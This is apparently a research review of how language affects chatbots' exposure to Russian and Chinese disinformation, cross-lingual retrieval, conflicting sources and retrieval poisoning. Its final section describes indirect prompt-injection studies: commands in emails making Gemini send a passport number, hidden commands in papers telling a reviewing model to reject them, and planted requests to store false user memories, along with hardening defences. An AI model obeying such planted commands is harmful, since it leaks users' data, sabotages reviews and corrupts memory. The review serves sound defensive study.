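CheckFirst, a Finnish technology company, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched Wikipedia for links to these sites. They found 1,907 links on 1,672 pages in 44 language editions. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) gives these counts, among others:

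| Wikipedia edition | Links to Pravda sites |
|---|---|
| Russian | 922 |
| Ukrainian | 580 |
| English | 133 |
| French | 28 |
| Bashkir | 28 |
| Chinese | 25 |
| Tatar | 25 |
| German | 19 |

The Russian and Ukrainian editions account for 79% of Wikipedia's links to the network. But the Bashkir edition has as many links as the French, which is many times larger, so a Bashkir article is far more likely to cite the network than a French one. Weaker checking in small editions could explain this, but so could geography, because Bashkir and Tatar are spoken mainly in Russia and editors writing about local affairs there tend to use Russian websites. Separating the two explanations would require comparing these editions with equally small ones in languages spoken outside Russia.

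A link also doesn't prove that the article is false or that somebody planted it. Most of the links lead to crimea-news.com, the network's oldest site, and in the Russian edition they mainly support biographies, chronologies and regional politics. DFRLab takes overlapping biographies in several languages as a sign of coordination, but Wikipedia editors often translate articles between editions and may have carried the sources over with the text.

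### What chatbots repeat in each language

The evidence for the open web comes from audits in which researchers ask chatbots about known false claims and grade the answers. Because these audits assess only the final answers, a gap between two languages may come from the pages available, the search, the model's training or its safeguards.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and licenses data on false claims to AI firms, tested ten chatbots in seven languages in January 2025. They included ChatGPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 2.0. NewsGuard's *AI’s Multilingual Failure* (2025) lists the following failure rates:

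| Language | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Russian | 55% |
| Chinese | 51% |
| Spanish | 48% |
| German | 43% |
| English | 43% |
| Italian | 39% |
| French | 34% |

The unrounded percentages are consistent with 300 answers per language. NewsGuard's *January 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) counted both false claims and non-responses as failures, so a chatbot that declined to answer more often in Russian would score worse in that language without repeating any false claims.

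The size of the language can't explain this order, since Russian and Chinese both have far more text online than Italian. NewsGuard attributes the order to chatbots using whatever is most widely available in a language, which in Russian and Chinese is often state media. That is plausible for the top of the table, but it doesn't explain why English did worse than French.

In July 2026 the company repeated the exercise in English and Mandarin with 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.5, Claude and DeepSeek. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) describes 660 prompts based on ten false pro-China claims. In each language, the company tested each claim with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. For the first two types of prompt, the chatbots gave false information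 in 33% of Mandarin answers and 24% of English ones. These rates leave out non-responses, so they don't show that Mandarin answers have improved since 2025.

Five of the claims were about Taiwan and five were aimed at the West. Splitting the results this way changes the picture:

| Topic of the false claim | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| The West | 15% | 25% |

The topic mattered more than the language. Switching from Western topics to Taiwan added 18 points in English and 13 in Mandarin, while switching from English to Mandarin added 5 to 10. Lin and Blachez suggest that Chinese state outlets dominate the sources because international media report little of Taiwan's local news.

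Two or three claims that did much worse in Mandarin could account for the whole language gap, which is about 20 answers out of 220 per language, with 22 answers for each claim. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's chatbot did worse in English. Still, the citations support the idea that answers in the two languages draw on different pages. The Mandarin answers cited the Chinese sites of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, nine times, while the English answers cited no Sputnik site.

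The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, found much less difference between languages. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek V3.2 in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Of the 300 answers, 60 per language, nearly 18% cited a source attributed to the Russian state. The count was 12 each in Spanish and Italian and 9 each in French and German, which leaves about 11 for English, and a difference of three answers is too small to mean much.

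The wording of the question had a larger effect. The chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources for 11% of neutral questions, 18% of slanted ones and 24% of those that demanded support for a fixed view. They used similar sources in all five languages. ChatGPT, for instance, cited the same English article from the Russian broadcaster RT, reposted on an Azerbaijani site, in reply to Italian, Spanish and German questions. When a chatbot searches across languages, the user's language does little to reduce or increase their exposure. However, ISD counted citations, and a chatbot can cite a source to dispute it.

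In a similar test from July 2026, the British think tank Demos took 50 false narratives from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group, and asked five models about them in English, German and French. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of answers treated the material as legitimate or endorsed it, and 52% rejected or debunked it. The published summary doesn't break these rates down by language, so the test doesn't settle the matter. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI says it offered only to developers and has since retired.

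### Smaller languages with a freer press

One smaller test helps separate how a language's size and the state of its press affect chatbots' answers. In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, a study for the research group Policy Genome, Samokhodskyi (2026) asked six chatbots seven questions about Russia's war against Ukraine. DeepSeek answered accurately in English and Ukrainian, but two of its seven Russian answers (29%) used Kremlin terms, such as "special military operation" for the invasion. Ukrainian has much less text online than Russian, so here DeepSeek answered better in the smaller language, though the difference was only two answers.

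The sources don't explain every failure in the same study. Alice, the chatbot of the Russian company Yandex, endorsed propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers. Samokhodskyi also recorded it writing a truthful answer about the Bucha massacre and then replacing it with a refusal, a behavior that changing web pages would not fix.

In the other test, in April 2025, four Nordic fact-checking organisations asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot about twelve Russian narratives in Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. Källkritikbyrån's *Så infiltrerar ryska propagandasidor AI-chattbottar i Norden* (2025) gives no rates by language, but reports that the chatbots usually recognised the propaganda and repeated it less often than in NewsGuard's tests. These languages have far fewer speakers than Russian or Chinese, but their countries have strong independent media.

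The failures involved recent or obscure stories. When the testers asked in Danish whether a Dane had died in an attack on a Ukrainian aviation school, Copilot wrongly said yes and cited only the Danish Pravda site. Denmark's defence minister had already publicly denied the story in January. In Swedish, Copilot also said yes, but linked to a Romanian news site.

### Deliberate seeding or data voids?

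Researchers disagree about why such pages turn up in chatbots' answers. Some think propagandists are publishing web pages for AI systems to train on or find in searches, a practice often called LLM grooming. Others point to data voids, topics with so few reliable pages that searches return whatever pages exist.

Evidence for seeding comes largely from the Pravda network's behavior. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that 97 of the network's sites published 20,273 articles in 48 hours, according to Källkritikbyrån. Yet The Decoder reported that one Pravda site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Publishing so much for so few readers makes sense if the articles are meant for machines, but also if the operators' sponsors reward volume.

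OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes Project 2026, a plan by the Kremlin-linked Social Design Agency to influence search engines and chatbots with thousands of fake websites and copies of Wikipedia. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence of intent by itself.

The network's intent doesn't show that it succeeded, and the main evidence that it did was a NewsGuard audit from March 2025. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots in English about 15 false stories from the network, and they repeated the stories in 33% of answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts, using obscure questions meant to get past safety filters, and counting some answers as repeating the claims when they had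 flagged them as disinformation.

Researchers tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on 22 April 2025. They gave each chatbot 13 English prompts, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four did both, using the Pravda link to support the claim.

They compared the two explanations by checking which prompts led to Pravda citations. Three prompts concerned well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Five came from NewsGuard, and five closely matched details found only in Pravda stories. They reasoned that if grooming had worked broadly, Pravda sites should appear in answers to all three kinds. None of the 96 answers about well-known claims cited a Pravda site. All 34 citations came from the ten narrower prompts.

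This is good evidence that Pravda sites surface mainly where other coverage is thin, but weaker evidence against seeding. A network that translates everything it can find will fill many voids without choosing them, and its operators may be content with that. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target voids, but argue that such a network would concentrate on niche topics, and this one doesn't. The sample is also narrow. The 416 answers came from only 13 prompts, and 28 of the 34 citations came from Copilot. All the prompts were in English, so the study can't show whether voids are more common in smaller languages.

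Both explanations can be true, according to an article in Lawfare, because some false stories reach search results after many sites repeat them, while others result from direct attempts to corrupt AI systems. In either case, a planted page is most effective where few other pages compete with it. Which explanation applies matters more for the remedy. If the cause is one network, companies can block its sites. But the Nordic testers found that ChatGPT refused to link to the older Pravda addresses while still linking to newer ones. In ISD's test, only two links led to the Pravda network, but other Russian state-attributed sources appeared in nearly a fifth of answers.

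Timing may explain some of the disagreement about rates. NewsGuard says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that it tests claims in the month they spread, and that later tests give different results partly because chatbots have begun to cite new debunks. A void can therefore close within weeks. Timing can't explain the whole gap between 33% and 5%, because the stories in the March 2025 audit went back as far as April 2022.

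Data voids may stay open longer in some languages, since a false story can now spread to many languages before anyone has checked it. In September 2026, DFRLab described a fabricated claim about Europe and a Russian ban on Armenian tomatoes that reached 18 languages in 29 hours. Fact-checkers rarely publish in that many languages, so a system answering in a language they don't cover has to find a correction written in another one.

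### Finding a fact-check in another language

In *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2025) asked six open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families to judge whether a previously fact-checked claim was relevant to a social media post. The data covered 20 languages and included 8,000 pairs in which the post and the claim were in the same language and 8,000 in which they were in different languages.

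Only 16% of the pairs were real matches, so a model could score 84% accuracy by always answering no. The researchers therefore used macro F1, which scores matches and non-matches separately and averages the two. With English instructions, the models averaged 67.2 out of 100 when the languages were the same and 61.0 when they differed. Letting Qwen3-8B reason before answering raised its scores to 80.4 and 71.3, but the gap remained.

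These averages show that matching across languages is harder, but not which languages are most affected. The two sets also contain different pairs, so the examples may account for some of the gap. The researchers also supplied the pairs for the models to judge, whereas a real system must first find the right fact-check among thousands, and a retriever biased toward the query's language could miss it.

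Vykopal and colleagues tested that search step with two embedding models and found that some fact-checks came up far more often than others, whether or not they fitted the post. These fact-checks typically dealt with claims that were widespread or simply worded. A correction of a local rumour, which may exist in only one language, is more likely to be missed.

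## When retrieved documents disagree, does their language decide which one the model believes?

Retrieving a correction in another language helps only if the model then uses it. Models can usually take a fact from a foreign-language document when no other document contains an answer. When two documents contradict each other, though, models tend to favor the one in the language of the question, and large recent models do this about as strongly as small ones.

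### Finding the answer and giving it in the right language

A model that receives a Korean question and a French passage has to find the answer in the French text and express it in Korean. A low score can mean the model failed at either step, but only its performance on the first step shows whether a French document can inform or mislead it.

In *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2025) tested four open models on question sets that together cover 48 languages. They gave each model one passage containing the answer, either in the language of the question or in another. On XQuAD, where the same passage exists in 12 languages, accuracy was considerably higher when the passage and the question shared a language. But the models often found the right answer and gave it in the passage's language, despite an instruction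 to use the user's. Answers also had to contain the exact expected wording, so a different transliteration of a name counted as an error.

Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems, because the model only has to output a letter. On exam questions in 42 languages, the language of the passage then made almost no difference to the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | No passage | Passage in the query language | Passage in another language |
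|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 46.6 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.8 | 45.2 | 45.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.1 | 66.0 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4 | 58.4 | 57.0 |

*Not All Languages are Equal* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows how much trouble older models could have answering in the right language. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was given English documents and told to reply in the language of the question, it scored 65 out of 100 if an answer in any language counted, but 21 if the answer had to be in the question's language.

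So even these small models could use a passage in a foreign language, and people who ask in smaller languages often depend on such passages. When Qi, Fernández and Bisazza retrieved passages from Wikipedia, 88% of the Khmer search questions had supporting passages only in other languages.

### Passages that distract

Retrievers also return passages that are on topic but don't contain the answer. To test their effect, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza gave the models one useful passage in a foreign language together with three distracting ones. These are the percentages of correct answers on MKQA, a set of search questions translated into many languages, counting correct answers in any language:

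| Passages supplied | Aya | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful passage alone | 71.1 | 56.5 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| With three distractors in the query language | 47.0 | 39.4 | 53.7 | 49.6 |
| With three distractors in other languages | 47.7 | 38.9 | 56.1 | 53.8 |

The distractors lowered the score by 9 to 24 points, while their language changed it by about 4 points at most. For Llama, distractors in the query language lowered the score slightly less than the others did. On the multiple-choice questions, no combination of three distractors lowered the score by more than 5 points.

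Every model did better on MKQA with three useful passages in foreign languages than with one useful passage in the query language. Aya, for example, scored 77.7 instead of 73.6.

These distractors were ordinary Wikipedia passages that lacked the answer, and most probably didn't offer a competing one. A false document does, so the effect could be larger with false documents even if it is small with these distractors.

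### Which documents models cite

Citations show more directly which document a model relies on. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025) started with English questions from a Reddit forum and several relevant English documents for each. They had OpenAI's o3 write short reports with citations, and kept 792 sentences whose single citation passed two automatic checks. They then asked six open models to supply the missing citation for each sentence. They translated the document that the sentence should cite and left everything else in English.

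Every model picked the correct document most often when it was in English. These are the percentages for four of them:

| Model | English | French | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 86.2 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 85.9 | 77.4 | 68.8 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6 | 48.4 | 41.3 | 30.4 |
| Aya23 8B | 60.0 | 48.5 | 27.2 | 22.4 |

Ki and colleagues interpret the gap as a preference. They report that models also favoured documents in the query language when the question was not in English, and frequently cited English documents that were irrelevant to the question. But part of the gap may come from difficulty in matching an English sentence to a machine-translated document. The two 8-billion-parameter models in the table lost over 30 points on Swahili, while the 27-billion-parameter Gemma lost 12, as we would expect if the smaller models read Swahili badly.

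### Territorial disputes

Ceuta is a Spanish city on the North African coast that Morocco claims. If a chatbot assigns it to Spain when asked in Spanish and to Morocco when asked in Arabic, each user gets their own side's answer. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of such cases called BordIRLines. It has 720 multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories, in 49 languages, with passages from Wikipedia.

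For each question, they retrieved the ten most relevant passages in two main ways. One search covered only the language of the question, and the other also covered English and the remaining claimants' languages. They measured consistency by counting how often the answers to the same question agreed between each pair of languages.

Searching only in the user's language had mixed results. Consistency rose from 64.2 to 74.3 for Command-R, a model trained for retrieval, but fell from 78.6 to 71.7 for GPT-4o-mini and from 79.9 to 77.2 for GPT-4o. Searching in several languages improved consistency, which reached 78.7 for Command-R. It also reduced geopolitical bias, measured separately, from 28.7 to 5.9 for Command-R and from 23.6 to 0.9 for GPT-4o-mini.

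This makes sense, because users of different languages now get much of the same evidence. But the benchmark rewards agreement, and a planted passage could make the answers consistently false if a search across editions returned it to everyone. Li, Luo and colleagues warn that biased or incorrect documents would harm Command-R more than the other models, because the supplied passages changed its answers most.

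Qi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that searching in many languages at once brings in related passages that contradict each other and so keep the model from the correct answer. They trained models to search first in the user's language, and to try other languages only if something is still missing. This avoids some conflicts but could also hide them, because if the first search returned a false page with a complete answer, the model might not search further.

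### When two documents contradict each other

In 2024, Wu and colleagues tested whether models favour documents in some languages over others. They rewrote Wikipedia articles with invented names and 22nd-century dates, so that models could not already know the answers, and supplied eight documents, each in a different language and with a different answer. Most of the six models favoured the English document overall, and they also tended to favour the one in the query language. With GPT-4o, the preference for the query language could be stronger than the preference for English. Its answers to Portuguese questions scored 48 for overlap with the Portuguese document's answer and 36 for overlap with the English one.

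Enough non-English documents giving the same answer could outweigh a single English document. It took three to match the English document with Qwen2-7B and four with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The English document had the most influence when it came first.

All eight answers in that test were equally fictional. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, instead paired one true passage with one false passage in a different language, and asked the question in the language of one or the other. They used ten languages, including Swahili, Icelandic and Bengali, and six models. They also checked beforehand whether each model knew the answer without any documents, which allows a comparison between the effect of language and the effect of knowledge. These are the percentages of correct answers for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

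| Type of question | Model knew the answer in | Question in the true passage's language | Question in the false passage's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about people, places and things | both languages | 79.5 | 37.6 |
| Facts about people, places and things | neither language | 65.2 | 16.6 |
| True-or-false questions that need reasoning | both languages | 82.0 | 58.0 |
| True-or-false questions that need reasoning | neither language | 47.8 | 19.4 |

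(The caption of the paper's table describes these groups as pairs of true and false passages, but its text describes them as states of the model's knowledge. Only the second reading fits, since a model shown two false passages would hardly be right 65% of the time.)

For simple facts, the language of the question made a difference of 42 to 49 points, while knowing the answer made a difference of 14 to 21. For the reasoning questions, knowledge mattered more than language.

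Zhao and colleagues also argue that the most persuasive languages differ by type of question. On reasoning questions, evidence in well-resourced languages such as English and Chinese was the hardest to override. On simple facts, passages in Swahili, Icelandic and Afrikaans corrected errors better than passages in Chinese or Japanese. The researchers attribute this to the Latin alphabet, which these three languages share with many of the names in the questions. If they are right, a model answering in English could pick up a false name more easily from a Swahili page than from a Chinese one, even if it was trained on little Swahili text.

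### The largest test so far

*Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest to directly answering this section's question. The researchers looked for facts that appear in a French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia article but not in the English article on the same subject, and produced about 12,000 questions from them, each in English and in the other language. They gave eight models, from Llama-3.1 8B to GPT-5.5, both articles in random order. For each model, they kept only questions that were about events after its training data ended and that it got wrong without the articles.

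In the first test, the English article lacked the fact. The five commercial models showed little or no difference between the two query languages. The three open models, all with about 8 billion parameters, gave the correct answer 12 to 18 points less often when the question was in English.

In the second test, the researchers had a model insert a plausible false detail into the English article, such as changing the network that aired a businessman's interview from TV Tokyo to Nippon TV. This time, every model depended heavily on the query language. On average, the share of correct answers was 55.7 percentage points higher when the question was in the language of the true article.

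To check that this was not peculiar to false English articles, Ki and colleagues swapped the roles, putting the true fact in the English article and the false one in the other. These are the percentages of answers that gave the true fact:

| Model | Question in English, like the true article | Question in the false article's language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.5 | 20.4 |
| Grok-4.3 | 80.9 | 27.1 |
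| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.6 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.9 | 25.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.7 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 86.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.6 | 28.7 |

Newer and larger models did not do better. The gap was 56 points for GPT-5.5 and 52 for GPT-4o, which is two years older.

Several checks support the finding. When both articles contained the true fact, the gap almost disappeared. GPT-5.5 cited the true article 90% of the time when asked in that article's language, and cited the false English article 80% of the time when asked in English. It also replied in the user's language about 96% to 98% of the time, so the known problem of answering in the wrong language can't explain the result. In a smaller test with 100 questions, the researchers added four documents from a web search, two in each language. GPT-5.5 still gave the true answer 85% of the time when asked in the true article's language, but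 only 17% of the time when asked in English.

The study offers little support for the idea that users of smaller languages are worse off at this stage. The models' answers did not vary in any clear way with how well-resourced the language was. For the three open models, the researchers could also measure the probability assigned to the true answer. The query language affected this probability most for Bengali (28 points) and least for French (13 points). This suggests that the query language has a stronger effect when it is less well-resourced, but the evidence covers only five languages and three small models.

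Ki and colleagues trained most of the preference for the user's language out of the open models. In Llama-3.1 8B, the gap fell from 63 points to between 1.5 and 2.3, depending on the training objective. But the training required knowing the correct answer to each question in advance, and removing the preference doesn't give a model a way to tell which document is false.

Often the best reply would be that the sources disagree, but the scores above don't record how often a model said so. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) describes a system meant to preserve such disagreements between Chinese and English sources instead of silently picking one side. The system did much better than a single call to a language model, but a simple rule-based program solved the original benchmark perfectly, so its conflicts must have been unusually easy to spot.

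### From conflicting documents to planted ones

Nobody wrote the false passages in these studies to deceive a particular system, yet even one was often enough to mislead a model. Zhao and colleagues also gave models a single false passage, in the language of the question, about facts the models had answered correctly without it. On average, the models kept the correct answer in only 13% of cases. The rate was 11% in Swahili, 14% in English and 16% in Chinese, so a false passage was about equally persuasive in all three. The researchers instructed the models to answer from the supplied text, which probably made them more compliant.

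The models' unaided accuracy was also lower in some languages. GPT-4o-mini could answer 53% of these questions unaided in English and 26% in Bengali. Multiplying these rates by the share of correct answers it kept after seeing the false passage gives about 5% of all questions in English and 3% in Bengali, so the model's own knowledge gave little protection in either language.

Tests of deliberate poisoning have rarely varied the language. In *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when several attackers want different false answers to the same question. The attacks interfered with each other, and one method's success rate fell from 74% without competition to 8% with it. In an appendix, they used mMARCO, a machine-translated version of a large English search collection, and found that language made little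 difference. Researchers who poisoned a code-generation system in 2025 found that the attack still worked when they translated the queries into Chinese and French.

The mMARCO result doesn't conflict with the strong language effect in *Where's Waldo?*. mMARCO is a translated collection with the same passages in every language, so a false text faces the same amount of competing evidence in each. If the question, the false text and the true ones are all in one language, a preference for the query language doesn't favor any text over the others. In native collections, the amount of competing evidence varies between languages.

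A rough calculation shows what the preference adds to the retrieval problem. In the Arabic and English legal collection of Amiraz and colleagues, the BGE-M3 retriever often missed Arabic documents when the question was in English. Suppose that the model repeats a false document whenever the true one fails to arrive. If both arrive, suppose that it repeats the false one in 80% of cases when that document is in the user's language, and in 25% when it is not. These figures are close to GPT-5.5's results in the swapped test, if we count every answer that missed the true fact as false. With the same assumptions about retrieval as before, the chances are:

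| User's language | False document | True document | Only the false one arrives | Both arrive | User gets the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | Arabic | 38% | 48% | 76% |
| Arabic | Arabic | English | 10% | 82% | 76% |
| English | Arabic | English | 8% | 48% | 20% |
| Arabic | English | Arabic | 7% | 82% | 28% |

When the false document is in the user's own language, the English speaker and the Arabic speaker both have a 76% chance of a false answer, counting both retrieval and the model's preference. Retrieval alone made the English speaker seem much worse off. The Arabic speaker's system usually retrieves the English correction, but the model usually answers from the false document anyway. These figures combine two studies with different texts, and *Where's Waldo?* did not test Arabic, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

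In the same study's first test, GPT-5.5 readily used a fact from a Korean or Bengali article when the English article lacked it. The facts were true, but the model had no independent way to verify them. This suggests a different risk, in which a false page in another language could supply the answer to an English question when English sources have little or nothing on the topic. Smaller models would be less exposed because they more often failed to use the non-English article.

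No published experiment yet combines documents originally written in low-resource languages, document pairs without English, and tracking of the same false document through both retrieval and answering. *Where's Waldo?* varies the query language and swaps which document is false, but one of the two documents is always in English, and the least-resourced language it covers is Bengali, which has over 300 million speakers. Its false documents are real Wikipedia articles with one fact changed, so they resemble a quiet wiki edit more than a page written to persuade. Zhao and colleagues include Swahili and Icelandic, but their passages are translations and they used no retriever. Without an experiment that combines these conditions, we can't say whether a Swahili speaker is more likely than an English speaker to receive a planted answer, or only more likely to receive one in Swahili.

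## Do instructions hidden in documents work better or worse in other languages?

Planted commands often work less well in languages that the model handles poorly, perhaps because a model has to understand a command before it can follow it. In three studies, commands translated from English were usually less effective than the originals, and in a few languages they had no clear effect. But the pattern depends on the model. Qwen3-32B, for example, followed Russian commands more often than English ones. A fourth study put English commands in documents in 20 other languages, where they worked about as well as in English documents.

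These studies changed the language of either the injection or the document. Unlike the MAPS benchmark, none of them changed the language of the user's request.

### Translated commands against Gemini 2.0

The earliest of the four is Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, May 2025). The researchers gave Gemini an email task in which one of the retrieved emails contained a planted command and the conversation included an invented passport number. The attack succeeded if the model called a function that would have sent the number to the attacker.

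An automated search produced the commands in English by trying many wordings on a version of Gemini 2.0 without added defences. The researchers then translated them into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. Translation lowered the success rate for 74% of the commands, especially those that had worked best in English. Some commands that had worked poorly in English improved, most of all in Chinese.

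Gemini 2.0 may have been safer outside English, but the way the commands were chosen could produce the same result. The search kept wordings that happened to work in English, and translation discards the wording. Suppose an average wording succeeds 30% of the time and the search keeps those that succeed 80% of the time. Their translations would tend to fall back towards 30%, even in a language the model understands perfectly. Weak commands would tend to improve when translated, for the same reason. A fairer comparison would run a separate search in each language and compare the best results.

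Even within English, wording can greatly affect whether a model follows a planted instruction. In their work on false memories, Pulipaka and colleagues tested 20 versions of the same planted request on 30 cases each. GPT-5.4 obeyed some versions every time and one version never. A translation that changes a command's tone could therefore change its success rate, even if the model knows both languages equally well.

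Shi and colleagues say that they did not study other languages systematically, and the four languages they used all have plenty of text online. They also tested the model by itself, without the further safeguards in Google's products. Google later trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of such attacks, but the paper gives no results by language for that model.

### Commands to reject a paper

In *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (December 2025) tested hidden commands in four languages on a model reviewing academic papers. They had a Llama 3 model, small enough to run on a laptop, give a score out of ten and a decision to each of 484 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference. They then repeated the reviews with a command on the first page, invisible to a human reader, telling the model to reject the paper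 and score it low. The command was either in English or machine-translated into Japanese, Chinese or Arabic.

| Injection language | Mean change in score | Papers with a harsher decision | Papers moved from acceptance to strong rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −6.16 | 99.2% | 52.5% |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 99.0% | 42.4% |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 88.0% | 22.1% |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 19.8% | 0% |

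(The last column gives shares of all 484 papers, including those the model had not accepted in the first place, so it could not have reached 100%.)

The Arabic command changed the decision for 37% of papers, but nearly half of those decisions became more lenient. This looks more like random disturbance than the model following the command. Any extra text can change a borderline decision, and the researchers did not test a harmless Arabic sentence for comparison. Counting every changed decision as a success would have overstated how often the Arabic command worked.

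Theocharopoulos and colleagues suggest that models follow instructions less reliably in some languages because so much of their instruction training is in English. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why hidden instructions worked so much worse in Arabic, which is also well-resourced, than in Japanese.

A technical fault could also explain the result. The researchers extracted the text from PDF files, which often scrambles right-to-left scripts, and they do not report checking that the Arabic command came through intact. The machine translation may also have been poor. The model saw only the first 6,000 characters of each paper, which could have cut off some commands, but this explanation is easier to rule out because the English command worked on 99% of papers from the same position.

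The study tested one model and one command, so it can't show whether Arabic commands are weak in general. In a later experiment, Qwen3-32B responded strongly to Arabic commands.

### English commands in documents in other languages

Someone who plants a command doesn't have to write it in the language of the document. In May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues tested an English command planted in 200 documents, mostly BBC news articles, in 20 languages including Amharic and Spanish. The command told the assistant to store a false memory about its user.

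The table shows how often, as a percentage, each model did so with no defence and with two kinds of prompt hardening (adding rules to a model's standing instructions). The simple version tells the assistant not to form memories from commands in outside documents. For the optimised version, an automated process improves the wording of such a rule.

| Model | No defence, English documents | No defence, other languages | Simple rule, English documents | Simple rule, other languages | Optimised rule, English documents | Optimised rule, other languages |
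|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 96.8 | 98.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 21.0 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0 | 87.5 | 86.6 | 77.0 | 6.2 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 95.5 | 89.4 | 94.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The English figures are for false memories about the user's preferences, beliefs and personal life. Most of the multilingual figures are close to these, and all are higher than the English rates for memories meant to change an agent's actions.

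Without a defence, five of the six models were within two points of their English rates. Kimi-K2.6's rate was 7.5 points lower, but this is weak evidence that foreign-language documents protected it. A simpler attack on the same model worked better in the multilingual documents than in the English ones (73.5% against 62.8%). The two sets also differ in content, since the English one includes computer code, patents and legal filings as well as news. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) found that an English instruction was more effective inside non-English text than inside English text.

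The published results pool all 20 languages, so they don't show directly whether low-resource languages differed from the rest. For some models, though, the totals show that any difference must be small. GPT-5.5 resisted the command in only one of the 200 documents. Half of the documents were in languages the paper labels low-resource, so the success rates for the two halves can differ by at most one percentage point. The maximum difference is two points for GPT-5.4 and nine for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

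Claude's total is much less informative. Claude resisted the instructions in 68 documents. If these were all in the low-resource half, the attack success rate would be 32% there and 100% in the other half, while an even split would give 66% in both. A breakdown by the paper's own labels might not settle the question either, because the paper counts Korean as low-resource and puts Swahili and Hausa in the better-resourced group.

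Prompt hardening also worked about equally well in both sets. The simple rule barely protected GPT-5.4 but stopped every attempt against Gemini, whatever the document's language. The optimised rule cut the attack success rate to 7.5% or less for every model. Marking documents as untrusted content, another defence in the study, left the success rate against GPT-5.4 at 69.6% with English documents and 67.0% with the others. The wording of the rule and the choice of model mattered much more than the document's language.

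The two hardening rules did not stop the models from saving things users themselves asked them to save. In 840 tests with direct requests to remember something, the models used their memory tool in all but one. What they saved matched the request 95% of the time.

These defence results apply only to English commands that the attacker had not adapted to the defence. A rule against English commands still worked when the surrounding text was in Amharic or Spanish, but the results don't show whether it would work against a command in Amharic.

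The study also shows that results can depend heavily on the software around a model. Pulipaka and colleagues took 100 English cases and swapped the setups that imitate each company's assistant, including the standing instructions, the memory tool and the way documents appear. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 97% of cases with the GPT-style setup, 3% with the Claude-style setup and 1% with the Gemini-style setup. These differences are far larger than any difference between English and multilingual documents in the study, so comparing languages across studies with different setups is unreliable.

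### Commands and query words in search results

Vo, Sanderson and colleagues made the widest comparison of injection languages in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (July 2026). They studied models that judge whether a passage is relevant to a search query. Researchers use such models to evaluate search engines, and a reranker does a similar job inside a retrieval system.

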